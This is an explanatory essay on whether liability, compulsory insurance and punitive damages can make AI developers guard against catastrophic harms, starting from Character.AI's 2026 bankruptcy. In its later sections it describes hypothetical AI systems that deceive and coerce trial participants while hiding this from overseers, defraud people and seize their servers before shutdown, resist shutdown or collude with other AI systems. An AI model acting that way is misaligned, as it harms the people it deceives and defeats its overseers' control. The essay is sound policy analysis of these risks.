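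Character.ai stopped users under 18 from chatting back and forth with its chatbots, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). It also removed Disney's characters after Disney demanded it in September 2025. In January 2026, Character.ai and Google agreed in principle to settle with five families. The lawsuits probably contributed to the new limits for minors, but it is hard to say how much, because regulators and California politicians were also pressing the company.

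On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The company estimated its assets and debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, Mint reported. It hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it at once through the case. The five settlements were not yet final, and the company had paid nothing under them, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters. The settlement amounts are unknown.

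Character.AI might well have failed even without the lawsuits. It blamed its financial trouble on the cost of computing power and AI staff as well as on legal expenses. Those operating costs far exceeded its income from advertising and subscriptions, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had lost its founders to Google, and by late summer its managers feared that it could not survive the departure of more employees, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Disney then hired 66 of its 86 employees, including the former chief executive, and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reported.

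On November 4, the bankruptcy court approved rules for selling the company, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). State attorneys general objected that Disney's hiring had disadvantaged other bidders. The judge let the sale go ahead but did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court may consider those separately later.

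On December 2 the company announced two winning bids. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, but would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Disney would pay $20 million for a license to the technology. Neither sale was final, and the judge was due to consider them on December 7, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

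The two bids come to $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's debts. The families will have to share whatever is available with the company's other creditors, and the costs of the bankruptcy will generally come out first. The states are negotiating their own settlement, which could also reduce what the families receive. The company may still have some cash, and Smirks and Pangs is offering other consideration that brings its bid to more than $32 million. But Disney's purchase also includes "certain Company claims," according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If these are claims Character.AI could have brought against others, creditors will lose whatever those suits might have earned.

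Google may be the families' best hope of full payment. The bankruptcy can pause suits against Character.AI, but it does not automatically settle claims against other defendants, and Google could easily pay.

Much of Character.AI's value lay in its engineers and its technology, and very little of that will reach the families. Disney expects to pay the people it hired about four times as much as both bids will bring in. A court can't sell a company's engineers to pay its debts, as it could its computers. Nobody has shown that Character.AI or its buyers arranged this to avoid the lawsuits, but a developer that feared a large judgment could do so deliberately.

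### The largest developers

Character.AI was small. In 2025, Trout examined whether larger developers could each pay a $20 billion court judgment for a disaster, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. He thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft would be unable to pay, because each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

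Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt if they were held liable for a large harm. Their main assets are algorithms, brands and employees, which are hard to turn into cash in a crisis. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the most valuable people can leave at once, as happened at Character.AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Neither was profitable, so each would have needed more money from investors after the disaster, and Trout could not tell whether investors would provide it or try to sell. He treated xAI as a special case, partly because it had the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion. But limited liability normally protects a shareholder's fortune just as it protects a parent company, so victims would usually get Musk's money only if he chose to put it into the company.

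OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Trout put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, but by September 2026 it was seeking new investment at about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Both companies could now probably raise $20 billion if their business survived the disaster.

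A developer's market value can fall sharply after a disaster because it depends on the profits investors expect the company to make. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes a $200 billion disaster. Customers leave, governments suspend its models, and its value falls by 90 percent before any court reaches a verdict. Victims can then collect at most $100 billion, half of what the developer owes them, even though the company was worth five times the harm before the disaster.

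The owners in this example have still lost the whole $1 trillion, which would have been a very strong reason to prevent the disaster. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says that the largest harms from AI would greatly exceed the liquidation value of AI companies (roughly, what their assets would sell for), and that judgments above that value deter nothing. This slightly understates the deterrent, because such a judgment can still cost the owners a company that was worth much more to them as a working business. But the owners lose customers only if people know whose system did the harm, and people may never find out if thieves use a stolen model.

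Some possible harms would be too large for even the most valuable companies to pay for. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. Even if OpenAI could sell itself for the full $1.4 trillion the day after such a catastrophe, the money would cover less than a tenth of the loss.

Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe. Halving the chance would save society $8 billion in expected harm and the company $700 million. The company would therefore pay for quite expensive precautions but reject many that were worth taking. Limiting the catastrophe to $2 trillion instead would save society $14 billion and the company nothing, because the damages would still exceed its worth. So liability can give a very large developer a substantial financial reason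 to prevent a catastrophe but none to make one less severe.

Trout thinks that inability to pay matters less for the leading developers than other problems, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Although he works for a company that insures AI risks, he also thinks insurance would do little about these developers' inability to pay, because they are already so large. But his conclusion is based on a $20 billion loss and doesn't carry over to a loss on the scale of COVID-19.

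### The wish to survive and the hope of rescue

The calculations so far assume that a developer cares only about money. Founders and managers may also want the company to survive because they believe in its mission or would lose their jobs. Trout notes that a company that wants to survive will take more care as the risk of bankruptcy from liability rises.

Suppose the people running the developer with $2 billion value its survival at another $10 billion. Halving the chance of a $20 billion harm is worth 1 percent of $12 billion to them, or $120 million, so they pay the $100 million. But cutting the harm to $5 billion is worth nothing to them, because that would bankrupt the company too. Valuing the company's survival gives them more reason to prevent an accident that would bankrupt it, but no reason to reduce the damage if the company would still go bankrupt.

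The wish to survive also helps less when a company is already failing. If managers expect to run out of money in a few months, avoiding a lawsuit won't save the company, and spending on safety may make it fail sooner. The pollution studies suggest that the wish to survive isn't enough for weak companies in general. If it were, the Texas insurance law would probably have changed little, and less solvent subsidiaries would not have polluted more once their parents were protected.

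An expected government rescue, however, weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a bailout or subsidy would limit how much the company can lose. Trout calls this "charity hazard." If the owners of the $2 billion developer think there is an even chance that the government would pay the victims and let them keep the company, halving the chance of the harm is worth only $10 million to them instead of $20 million. Rescue is most plausible for the largest developers, whose systems many businesses and public services may depend on. These developers also have the most to lose without a rescue, so the hope of a bailout could weaken liability for the companies it would otherwise influence most.

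The effect of a government bailout depends on its terms. If the government paid the victims but left the shareholders with nothing, the shareholders would have as much reason to be careful as they would without a bailout, and the victims would be better off. A government might find it hard to insist on these terms in an emergency if it needed the company's managers and engineers to keep essential systems running.

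## Whether compulsory insurance closes the gap

Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, because a driver with no savings could otherwise injure someone and pay almost nothing. A legislature could treat AI developers the same way. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a developer gains little by insuring against harm it could never pay for.

Weil argued for compulsory insurance in July 2026. Victims who won a large judgment could collect from an insurer as well as from the developer. The insurer would charge premiums in advance, so the developer would start paying for a possible disaster when it deployed the system, perhaps years before any trial. Weil would consider the law to be working properly if the premium made a release unprofitable.

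### Paying for the harm in advance

The developer with $2 billion in assets had a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The best precaution for society was a $50 million monitoring system that would limit the harm to $5 billion, but the developer gained nothing by buying it. If the law requires the developer to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $400 million without monitoring and $100 million with it. The developer then buys the system because it saves more on the premium than the system costs.

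A smaller amount of cover may change nothing. The table shows the developer's total cost for each choice, made up of the precautions, the premium and the expected loss of its own assets. The insurer pays first, and the developer pays only when the cover runs out.

| Required cover ($ millions in other columns) | Do nothing | Halve the chance | Limit the harm | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 120 | 90 | 170 |
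| $2 billion | 80 | 140 | 130 | 190 |
| $10 billion | 240 | 220 | 150 | 200 |
| $20 billion | 400 | 300 | 150 | 200 |

With $2 billion of cover, the developer still does nothing. Even the smaller harm of $5 billion would use up the cover and everything the developer owns, so limiting the harm wouldn't lower its costs. Monitoring is worth buying only if the required cover exceeds $5.5 billion.

Insurance also affects whether the developer releases the system. Without it, any release that earns more than $40 million is profitable. With $20 billion of cover, that threshold rises to $150 million, which is also the lowest possible cost of the release to society.

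### Moral hazard

These figures assume that the insurer knows whether the developer has bought the monitoring system. If the insurer charges $400 million either way, the developer saves nothing by buying the system. The developer also no longer stands to lose its own $2 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving customers to pay part of each claim, inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, refusing to cover those who don't take certain precautions, or refusing to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Some also look for better precautions. American auto insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how safe cars are.

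In his 2025 paper, Trout proposes a two-step test of whether insurance reduces harm on balance. He first identifies what is wrong with the decisions companies make without insurance, because an insurer can't improve decisions that are already right. He then considers whether insurers can tell how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly, and whether they have enough reason to try.

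Trout finds two problems at the leading AI companies besides the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying. A serious accident at one company would also hurt the reputation of all of them. Insurers could correct some of the overconfidence. They have more practice thinking about rare disasters, partly because their regulators require it. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. Trout sees much less room for improvement in small, frequent accidents that hurt a company's own customers, since those customers can take their business elsewhere.

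The evidence on how well insurers control moral hazard is mixed. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small and frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Another found strong evidence that auto insurance encourages careless driving.

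An insurer can also cut its losses by making its customers harder to sue. According to Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, hire lawyers who bury damning information about their customers. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry might even want safety standards to stay low, because if one customer adopted a safer method, courts might expect the same of the others, and the insurer would have to pay more claims.

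### What the premium measures

Insurers have to measure something to set premiums that reflect how careful a developer is, so compulsory insurance brings back the problems of metric-based rules. Weil expects insurers to base premiums on the compute used in training, capability and safety evaluation results, and how widely the developer deploys its systems. They would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward transparency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using evaluation scores to make up for the lack of past claims.

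*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes that companies selling AI legal advice pay premiums based on measured performance, with insurers continuously checking that performance stays above set thresholds. This measure is closely related to the harm, because a system that gives fewer wrong answers should hurt fewer clients. A score for dangerous capabilities is much less informative about whether thieves can steal the model.

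In the two-task example, suppose the developer must insure the half of the harm that strict liability makes it pay for, and still bears the other half itself. The insurer can score testing but not security. Each unit of testing prevents $8 million of harm and so saves the insurer $4 million in claims. If the insurer takes $4 million off the premium for each unit, the developer does 7.3 units of testing and 1.3 of security. The total is $160.7 million, which is worse than with no liability.

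The insurer loses money on this discount. Before the discount, the developer did 2 units of testing and 4 of security, and the insurer broke even on a $72 million premium. The extra testing lowers the premium to about $51 million but lowers claims only to $64 million, because the developer gives up half a unit of security for each unit of testing it adds. Each added unit of testing therefore saves the insurer only $1.5 million, and the insurer has to cut the discount to that amount to break even.

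This equals the regulator's best bonus, and the total is the same $156.5 million. But the regulator needed to know the developer's costs to calculate the bonus, whereas the insurer could find the same figure from its own claims. A regulator who set the bonus at $6 million would lose no money and might never notice the mistake.

An insurer can also do better than the regulator's best bonus. If the policy makes the developer pay half of each claim, it has more reason to work on security, even when the insurer can't see that work. If the insurer can inspect security and discount the premium properly for it, the result is best for society.

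| Insurance arrangement | Testing (*m*) | Security (*u*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, developer able to pay for all harm | 4 | 8 | 144 |
| Full cover, flat premium | 2 | 4 | 158 |
| Full cover, discount of 4 per unit of testing | 7.3 | 1.3 | 160.7 |
| Full cover, discount of 1.5 per unit of testing | 4 | 3 | 156.5 |
| Cover for half of each claim, discount of 0.75 per unit of testing | 4 | 5.5 | 147.1 |
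| Full cover, discounts of 4 for testing and 5 for security | 4 | 8 | 144 |

None of these arrangements improves on strict liability for a developer that can pay the judgments against it. Requiring a very rich company to carry full cover for ordinary accidents is therefore a poor policy.

The insurer's advantage over the regulator also depends on having enough claims to learn from. An insurer that covers chatbot errors may see hundreds of claims a year, but one that covers engineered pathogens might see none for decades, so its discounts would be guesses. Even frequent claims go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by themselves is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's systems. They propose relying more on evaluation scores, but without claims to check them against, an insurer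 can't easily tell when a score is misleading.

Insurers can at least change their methods quickly. Commercial liability policies usually run for a year, and Weil expects a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights to prompt a reassessment before renewal.

### When the insurer has little to lose

Some proposals that Weil criticizes would have developers choose and pay private organizations to certify their safety. He expects lenient certifiers to win the most business, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer, however, would have to pay for the harm.

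Weil accepts that this argument fails for extreme catastrophes. An insurer with $5 billion in capital loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $5 billion one, so it is judgment-proof too. He thinks that if the disaster is also very unlikely, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

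Competition can also weaken an insurer's caution. In a "soft market", insurers cut their prices to win customers. Trout expects the same in a new market for AI cover, where insurers would also want to collect claims data before their rivals do. In the two-task example, an insurer that knew the right discount was $1.5 million might still offer $4 million to attract a large developer.

The biggest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects Google and Microsoft to do this if the law allows it. The parent bears a captive's losses, so the captive would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence or its haste to beat rivals. Trout would not let captives satisfy the requirement.

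### Cyber insurance and nuclear power

Cyber insurers have predicted their total losses fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber claims that year came to only 32 percent of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic. But policies often exclude catastrophic attacks or cover them only up to low limits, so this record doesn't show that insurers can price a catastrophe.

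Schwarcz and Wolff stress that cyber insurers struggle to tell how risky a particular company's technology is, and they expect the same problem with AI. Premiums depend heavily on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, which makes them close to the flat premium in the table. Trout replies that such a premium still discourages companies from deploying risky systems too widely. That is true, but a tax on deployment would do the same, and neither would reward better security. His stronger point is that insurers can make precautions a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

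Nuclear power provides better evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It required operators to carry insurance, clarified who was liable, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their capital in a specialist insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and help set its premium. Its plant ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's reports and the industry's safety index.

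A 1981 study worked out from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

These results show that insurers judged the risk well, but not that they lowered it, because government inspectors were monitoring the same plants. Reactors also change slowly, unlike AI models. The pool has never had to cover the whole loss from a meltdown, and its maximum payout, adjusted for inflation, has hardly grown since 1957.

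The government charged nuclear operators a fixed amount per unit of each plant's maximum power output for coverage above private insurance. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this can't have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller reactor. A premium based mainly on training compute would have the same weakness. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) still treats the nuclear system as a successful precedent for AI. He says insurers can act partly as regulators but can't fully replace them.

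### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI is unintentional. Older cyber, professional and general liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

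Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies, and some sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters now cover losses from chatbot errors. It isn't clear that insurers examine their customers' precautions closely. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

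*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a standard list of conditions for insuring a risk, including random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and an affordable premium. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

Trout and colleagues think explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. The group includes staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover. Weil and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. Many of them would benefit from a larger insurance market, which is a reason to doubt the 2030 forecast. Their warning that AI agents are becoming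 harder to insure is more credible, since it doesn't help them sell policies.

If a law required developers to buy large amounts of cover today, they would probably find few willing insurers. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that some companies might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 percent for cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At 8 percent, the $10 billion of cover in the example would cost $800 million a year, four times its fair price, and the developer might have to abandon even a useful system.

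### Harm beyond private capital

Trout's 2025 proposal would require a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes for about $2 billion or more. Their policies could not exclude catastrophes such as those involving biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He thinks a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would do little good, because insurers would spread their attention over many companies and mostly cover small accidents.

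To solve the shortage of insurers, Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies into a pool. Members of a mutual share the savings when losses fall, and the developers could lend it their engineers. But a mutual with only a few members, all hurrying to release new models, might find it hard to refuse any of them. Its cover would also have to be much larger than $2 billion to make the developer in the example buy monitoring. Trout says companies' safety efforts probably change little once damages pass a certain level. That may be right for precautions that make an accident less likely, but it doesn't hold for those that make one less severe.

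Trout's employer could gain from a law requiring AI insurance, although he expects his version to give one specialist insurer a monopoly. He says the company didn't fund the paper.

Shared residual liability, the subject of a 2025 paper by Benjamin Gil Friedman, would make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. Weil compares this to the Price-Anderson Act, under which the operators of all licensed reactors may have to pay after an accident at any one of them. Suppose the $2 billion developer has four much larger rivals, which would split the remaining $18 billion if it caused the $20 billion disaster. Each rival's expected loss is 2 percent of $4.5 billion, or $90 million. If the developer bought the monitoring system, that would fall to $15 million. Any rival would therefore gain by paying the full $50 million for the system, though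 each would prefer that another rival paid.

The developer that causes the disaster still loses no more than its own $2 billion, so shared liability works only if rivals can find out what it is doing and pressure it. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. To do the same, AI developers would have to open their work to direct competitors, which they have strong commercial reasons to avoid. Rivals should also pay only what the responsible developer can't. If they shared the whole loss, a developer rich enough to pay in full would lose less than if it were liable alone.

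Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a compute threshold, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The experts, including the developers, would also predict one another's answers, and the government would pay more for answers that proved more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for experts who expect most others to be honest. Since developers would want to understate the danger of their own runs, the government could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

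In his sample survey question, Trout asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. Fees based on the answers would be the same for careful and careless developers that used the same amount of compute. To reward care, the survey would need questions about each developer's precautions, which outside experts couldn't answer without inspecting those precautions. Trout also says his survey method needs more testing.

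Tran questions whether the public should cover private AI risks at all. Governments have done so for vaccines and nuclear energy, but the public benefit of a commercial AI system may be less clear. Trout answers that the public already bears the risk, because no government could credibly promise to leave the victims of a disaster without help. With a fee, developers would at least pay for that protection.

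There is also a case for arranging the government's share before a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The government has since agreed to share the cost of terrorism insurance, with total payouts capped at $100 billion a year. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers withdrew in the same way.

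Weil thinks compulsory insurance can help prevent the largest harms even if it doesn't cover them. He says the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for those two precautions but less so for work that matters mainly in a catastrophe, such as stopping a model from helping to design a pathogen, because an insurer that never expects to pay for a pandemic has little reason to offer a discount for that work.

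## Punitive damages for harms no court could compensate

No company could pay a $16 trillion judgment, and after a severe enough disaster there might be no court left to order one. Weil would therefore make developers pay for such disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm could have been much worse. He builds on an older argument about wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability.

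### Making up for the cases that escape

The remedy is to raise damages in the cases that victims do win, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998) defend it as a general rule in *Punitive Damages*:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the injurer has to pay

If a company causes 100 accidents that cost $1 million each, but only 25 victims can prove their cases, each winner gets $1 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, so the company pays the full $100 million. By the same rule, a company that is certain to be held liable should ordinarily pay no punitive damages, however badly it behaved, because compensation already gives it the right incentive. Polinsky and Shavell make a possible exception for people who profit from malicious acts. American courts instead emphasize how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages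 against a corporation do much to punish the employees at fault, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), believed a large oil company had paid for the 1998 article. Companies whose accidents everyone can see would gain from the article's rule. But Calandrillo, whose *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010) defends much the same rule, helped write a brief in favor of punitive damages against Exxon.

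*Deterrence and Damages* calls the rule the "multiplier principle" and notes that some judges have begun to accept it as a possible reason for punitive damages. The rule's effect depends on how the court sets the multiplier. Suppose the company destroys records, so that only 10 victims can prove their cases. If the court still multiplies by four, the company pays $40 million and has saved $60 million by destroying the records. The court could instead calculate a new multiplier of ten for this company, which would then pay $100 million again, but only if the court knew how many victims there were.

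### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends this reasoning to developers who escape liability because nobody could collect from them. On the AXRP podcast, he described a release with a 50 percent chance of making a company $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and one-millionth of that is $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain, even ignoring future generations, but the company would still expect to profit from the release.

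Ordinary damages can't correct this. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, which would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure of about $10 million each. His paper used a limit of $1 trillion, but he would have courts start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. Compensation would deal with harms below the limit, and punitive damages with the risk of harms above it.

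Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug makes 100 people ill, and each proves a loss of $100,000. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so Weil would award each patient $20 million in punitive damages. These damages would total 200 times the $10 million in compensation.

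*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a follow-up post by Weil, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes that no court could compensate, or $2 billion in the example. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff's share is *CP* divided by *CT*, here $100,000 out of $10 million, or one-hundredth.

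*EP* is an elasticity that measures how far preventing the plaintiff's injury would also prevent a catastrophe. If the precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms. If *EP* is 1 for half of the patients and 0.2 for the others, *EA* is 0.6. Each patient in the first group would then get about $33.3 million, and each in the second about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion.

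These punitive damages fall when a precaution makes a catastrophe less severe, whereas ordinary damages would bankrupt the developer either way. In Weil's example, if monitoring cut a catastrophe's average harm from $1 trillion to $250 billion, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $500 million.

### When a warning case is unlikely

Damages in the clinical trial case would give the developer a full incentive only if such a case were certain to arise. If the developer expects a one-in-ten chance of facing one, a $2 billion award costs it $200 million on average, one-tenth of the expected catastrophic loss. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, for the same reason that Polinsky and Shavell divide by the probability of paying.

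| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Award if a warning case is certain | Award if it is 10% likely | Award if it is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |

Weil's formula gives these awards if *CT* is the harm a court would have expected beforehand. A 10 percent chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million. Each patient's share is then one-tenth instead of one-hundredth, so 100 patients get $200 million each, or $20 billion in total.

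Weil's post defines *CT* as total expected harm, but then says that estimating it is just a matter of "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done." He reasons that the developer will presumably withdraw a system once it has failed, so there is no later harm to count. That is reasonable for later harm, but it ignores the chance that the failure might never have come to light. His clinical trial example uses the actual harm of $10 million. With a 10 percent chance of a warning case, the choice between expected and actual harm changes the award by a factor of ten.

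Whether courts base punitive damages on expected or actual harm could decide whether a developer takes a precaution. Suppose a developer could spend $500 million to halve the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, which would save society $1 billion on average. If courts use expected harm, the developer also saves $1 billion in expected punitive damages, so it takes the precaution. If they use actual harm, it saves only $100 million, so it doesn't.

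But awards this large bring back the problem of insolvency. If the chance of a warning case is 10 percent, the award must be $20 billion, which a developer worth $50 billion could pay, so it would still have the full incentive. If the chance is 1 percent, the award must be $200 billion, which it could not pay. It would then expect to lose at most $500 million, a quarter of the expected catastrophic loss. A developer worth $2 billion would expect to lose at most $20 million.

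Weil told AXRP that the scheme doesn't need many warning cases. If developers think one is likely, they may work so hard to avoid it that none ever happens. He still thinks a few would be useful, and Filan suggested that ten would be much better than one because differences between juries would even out. Weil accepts that the scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

The main uncertainty is how often a dangerous system would cause a smaller harm that someone could sue over before it caused a catastrophe. Weil expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves because they have narrow goals and don't mind getting caught, like the one in the clinical trial. Others might try to gain power too early, for example by defrauding people to build up resources and take over the server they run on before their operators shut them down. The victims could then sue. A more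 capable system might wait until it was likely to succeed, so nobody would have a case before the catastrophe.

Some warning signs also involve no injury. Suppose a model gives useful advice to someone planning an attack with a pathogen, and the police arrest him before he can carry it out. The developer owes nothing because there is no injured plaintiff, even though the danger was as great as in any case a court might hear.

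### Estimating *N*

A court has to estimate *N*, because the catastrophe didn't happen, and Weil proposes to base the estimate partly on model evaluations. Evaluators would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance that a system can help make a dangerous pathogen, a 1 percent chance that this would lead to an attack if it can, and an average loss of $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion to *N*. A 50 percent chance that the system can shut down power grids, a 0.1 percent chance that it would if it could, and a loss of $500 billion add another $250 million. Weil treats the sum as a lower bound, because the list may leave out other routes to catastrophe. He would also consider general signs of danger, such as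 deception, resistance to shutdown and collusion with other AI systems.

A developer that expects juries to rely on such tests has a reason to do well on them, whether or not this makes its system safer. Suppose juries in the two-task example charge the developer for the half of the harm it doesn't already bear, but can judge only its testing and assume its security is average. The total is then $160.7 million, which is worse than without liability and the same as when an insurer gives a full discount for testing alone.

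A jury's estimate of risk may be harder to game than a published benchmark. Experts can design new tests after the failure, which the developer can't prepare for, and lawyers can obtain internal documents and question staff about security. The distortion is therefore probably smaller than with a score that regulators announce in advance, but liability for catastrophes still requires measurement.

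Hindsight is another difficulty. Weil says that the failure of a specific system gives juries better information than regulators had. But in his post he also says that *N* should be what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, so evaluators shouldn't raise their estimates because of the failure. On AXRP he said that the failure can reveal what the developer knew or should have known, as long as juries don't read too much into it. If juries are careful about this, the failure helps them see which dangers to investigate but helps much less in estimating the odds. If they aren't, developers will pay damages for unexpected harms as though they had expected them.

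The estimate also depends on how courts value lives. Weil points out that in almost every US state, nobody can sue for the value of a dead person's life to that person. Relatives can sue for what they have lost, and the estate can claim for pain and expenses before death. Followed literally, these rules would put the damages for sudden and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to reach such an absurd result. He still wants legislatures to change the rules, because the rules also undervalue deaths in smaller catastrophes.

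### Hanson's checklist

Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a cruder formula that would leave juries less to decide. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, was concerned with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thought that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, and that higher damages for closer misses would also make developers work to avoid the worst case. His formula is

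*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*

*D* is the damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose, and *k* (which Hanson calls *N*) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions include the system improving itself, deceiving people on purpose, being monitored carelessly by its owners, and fighting them for control.

In the clinical trial, a jury might find that the system acted as an agent, that it deceived people, and that its owners monitored it carelessly. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, these three conditions bring the damages to $11 million × 8, or $88 million. One more condition would double them, and all eight would bring them to about $2.8 billion, or about $72 billion if *F* is 3.

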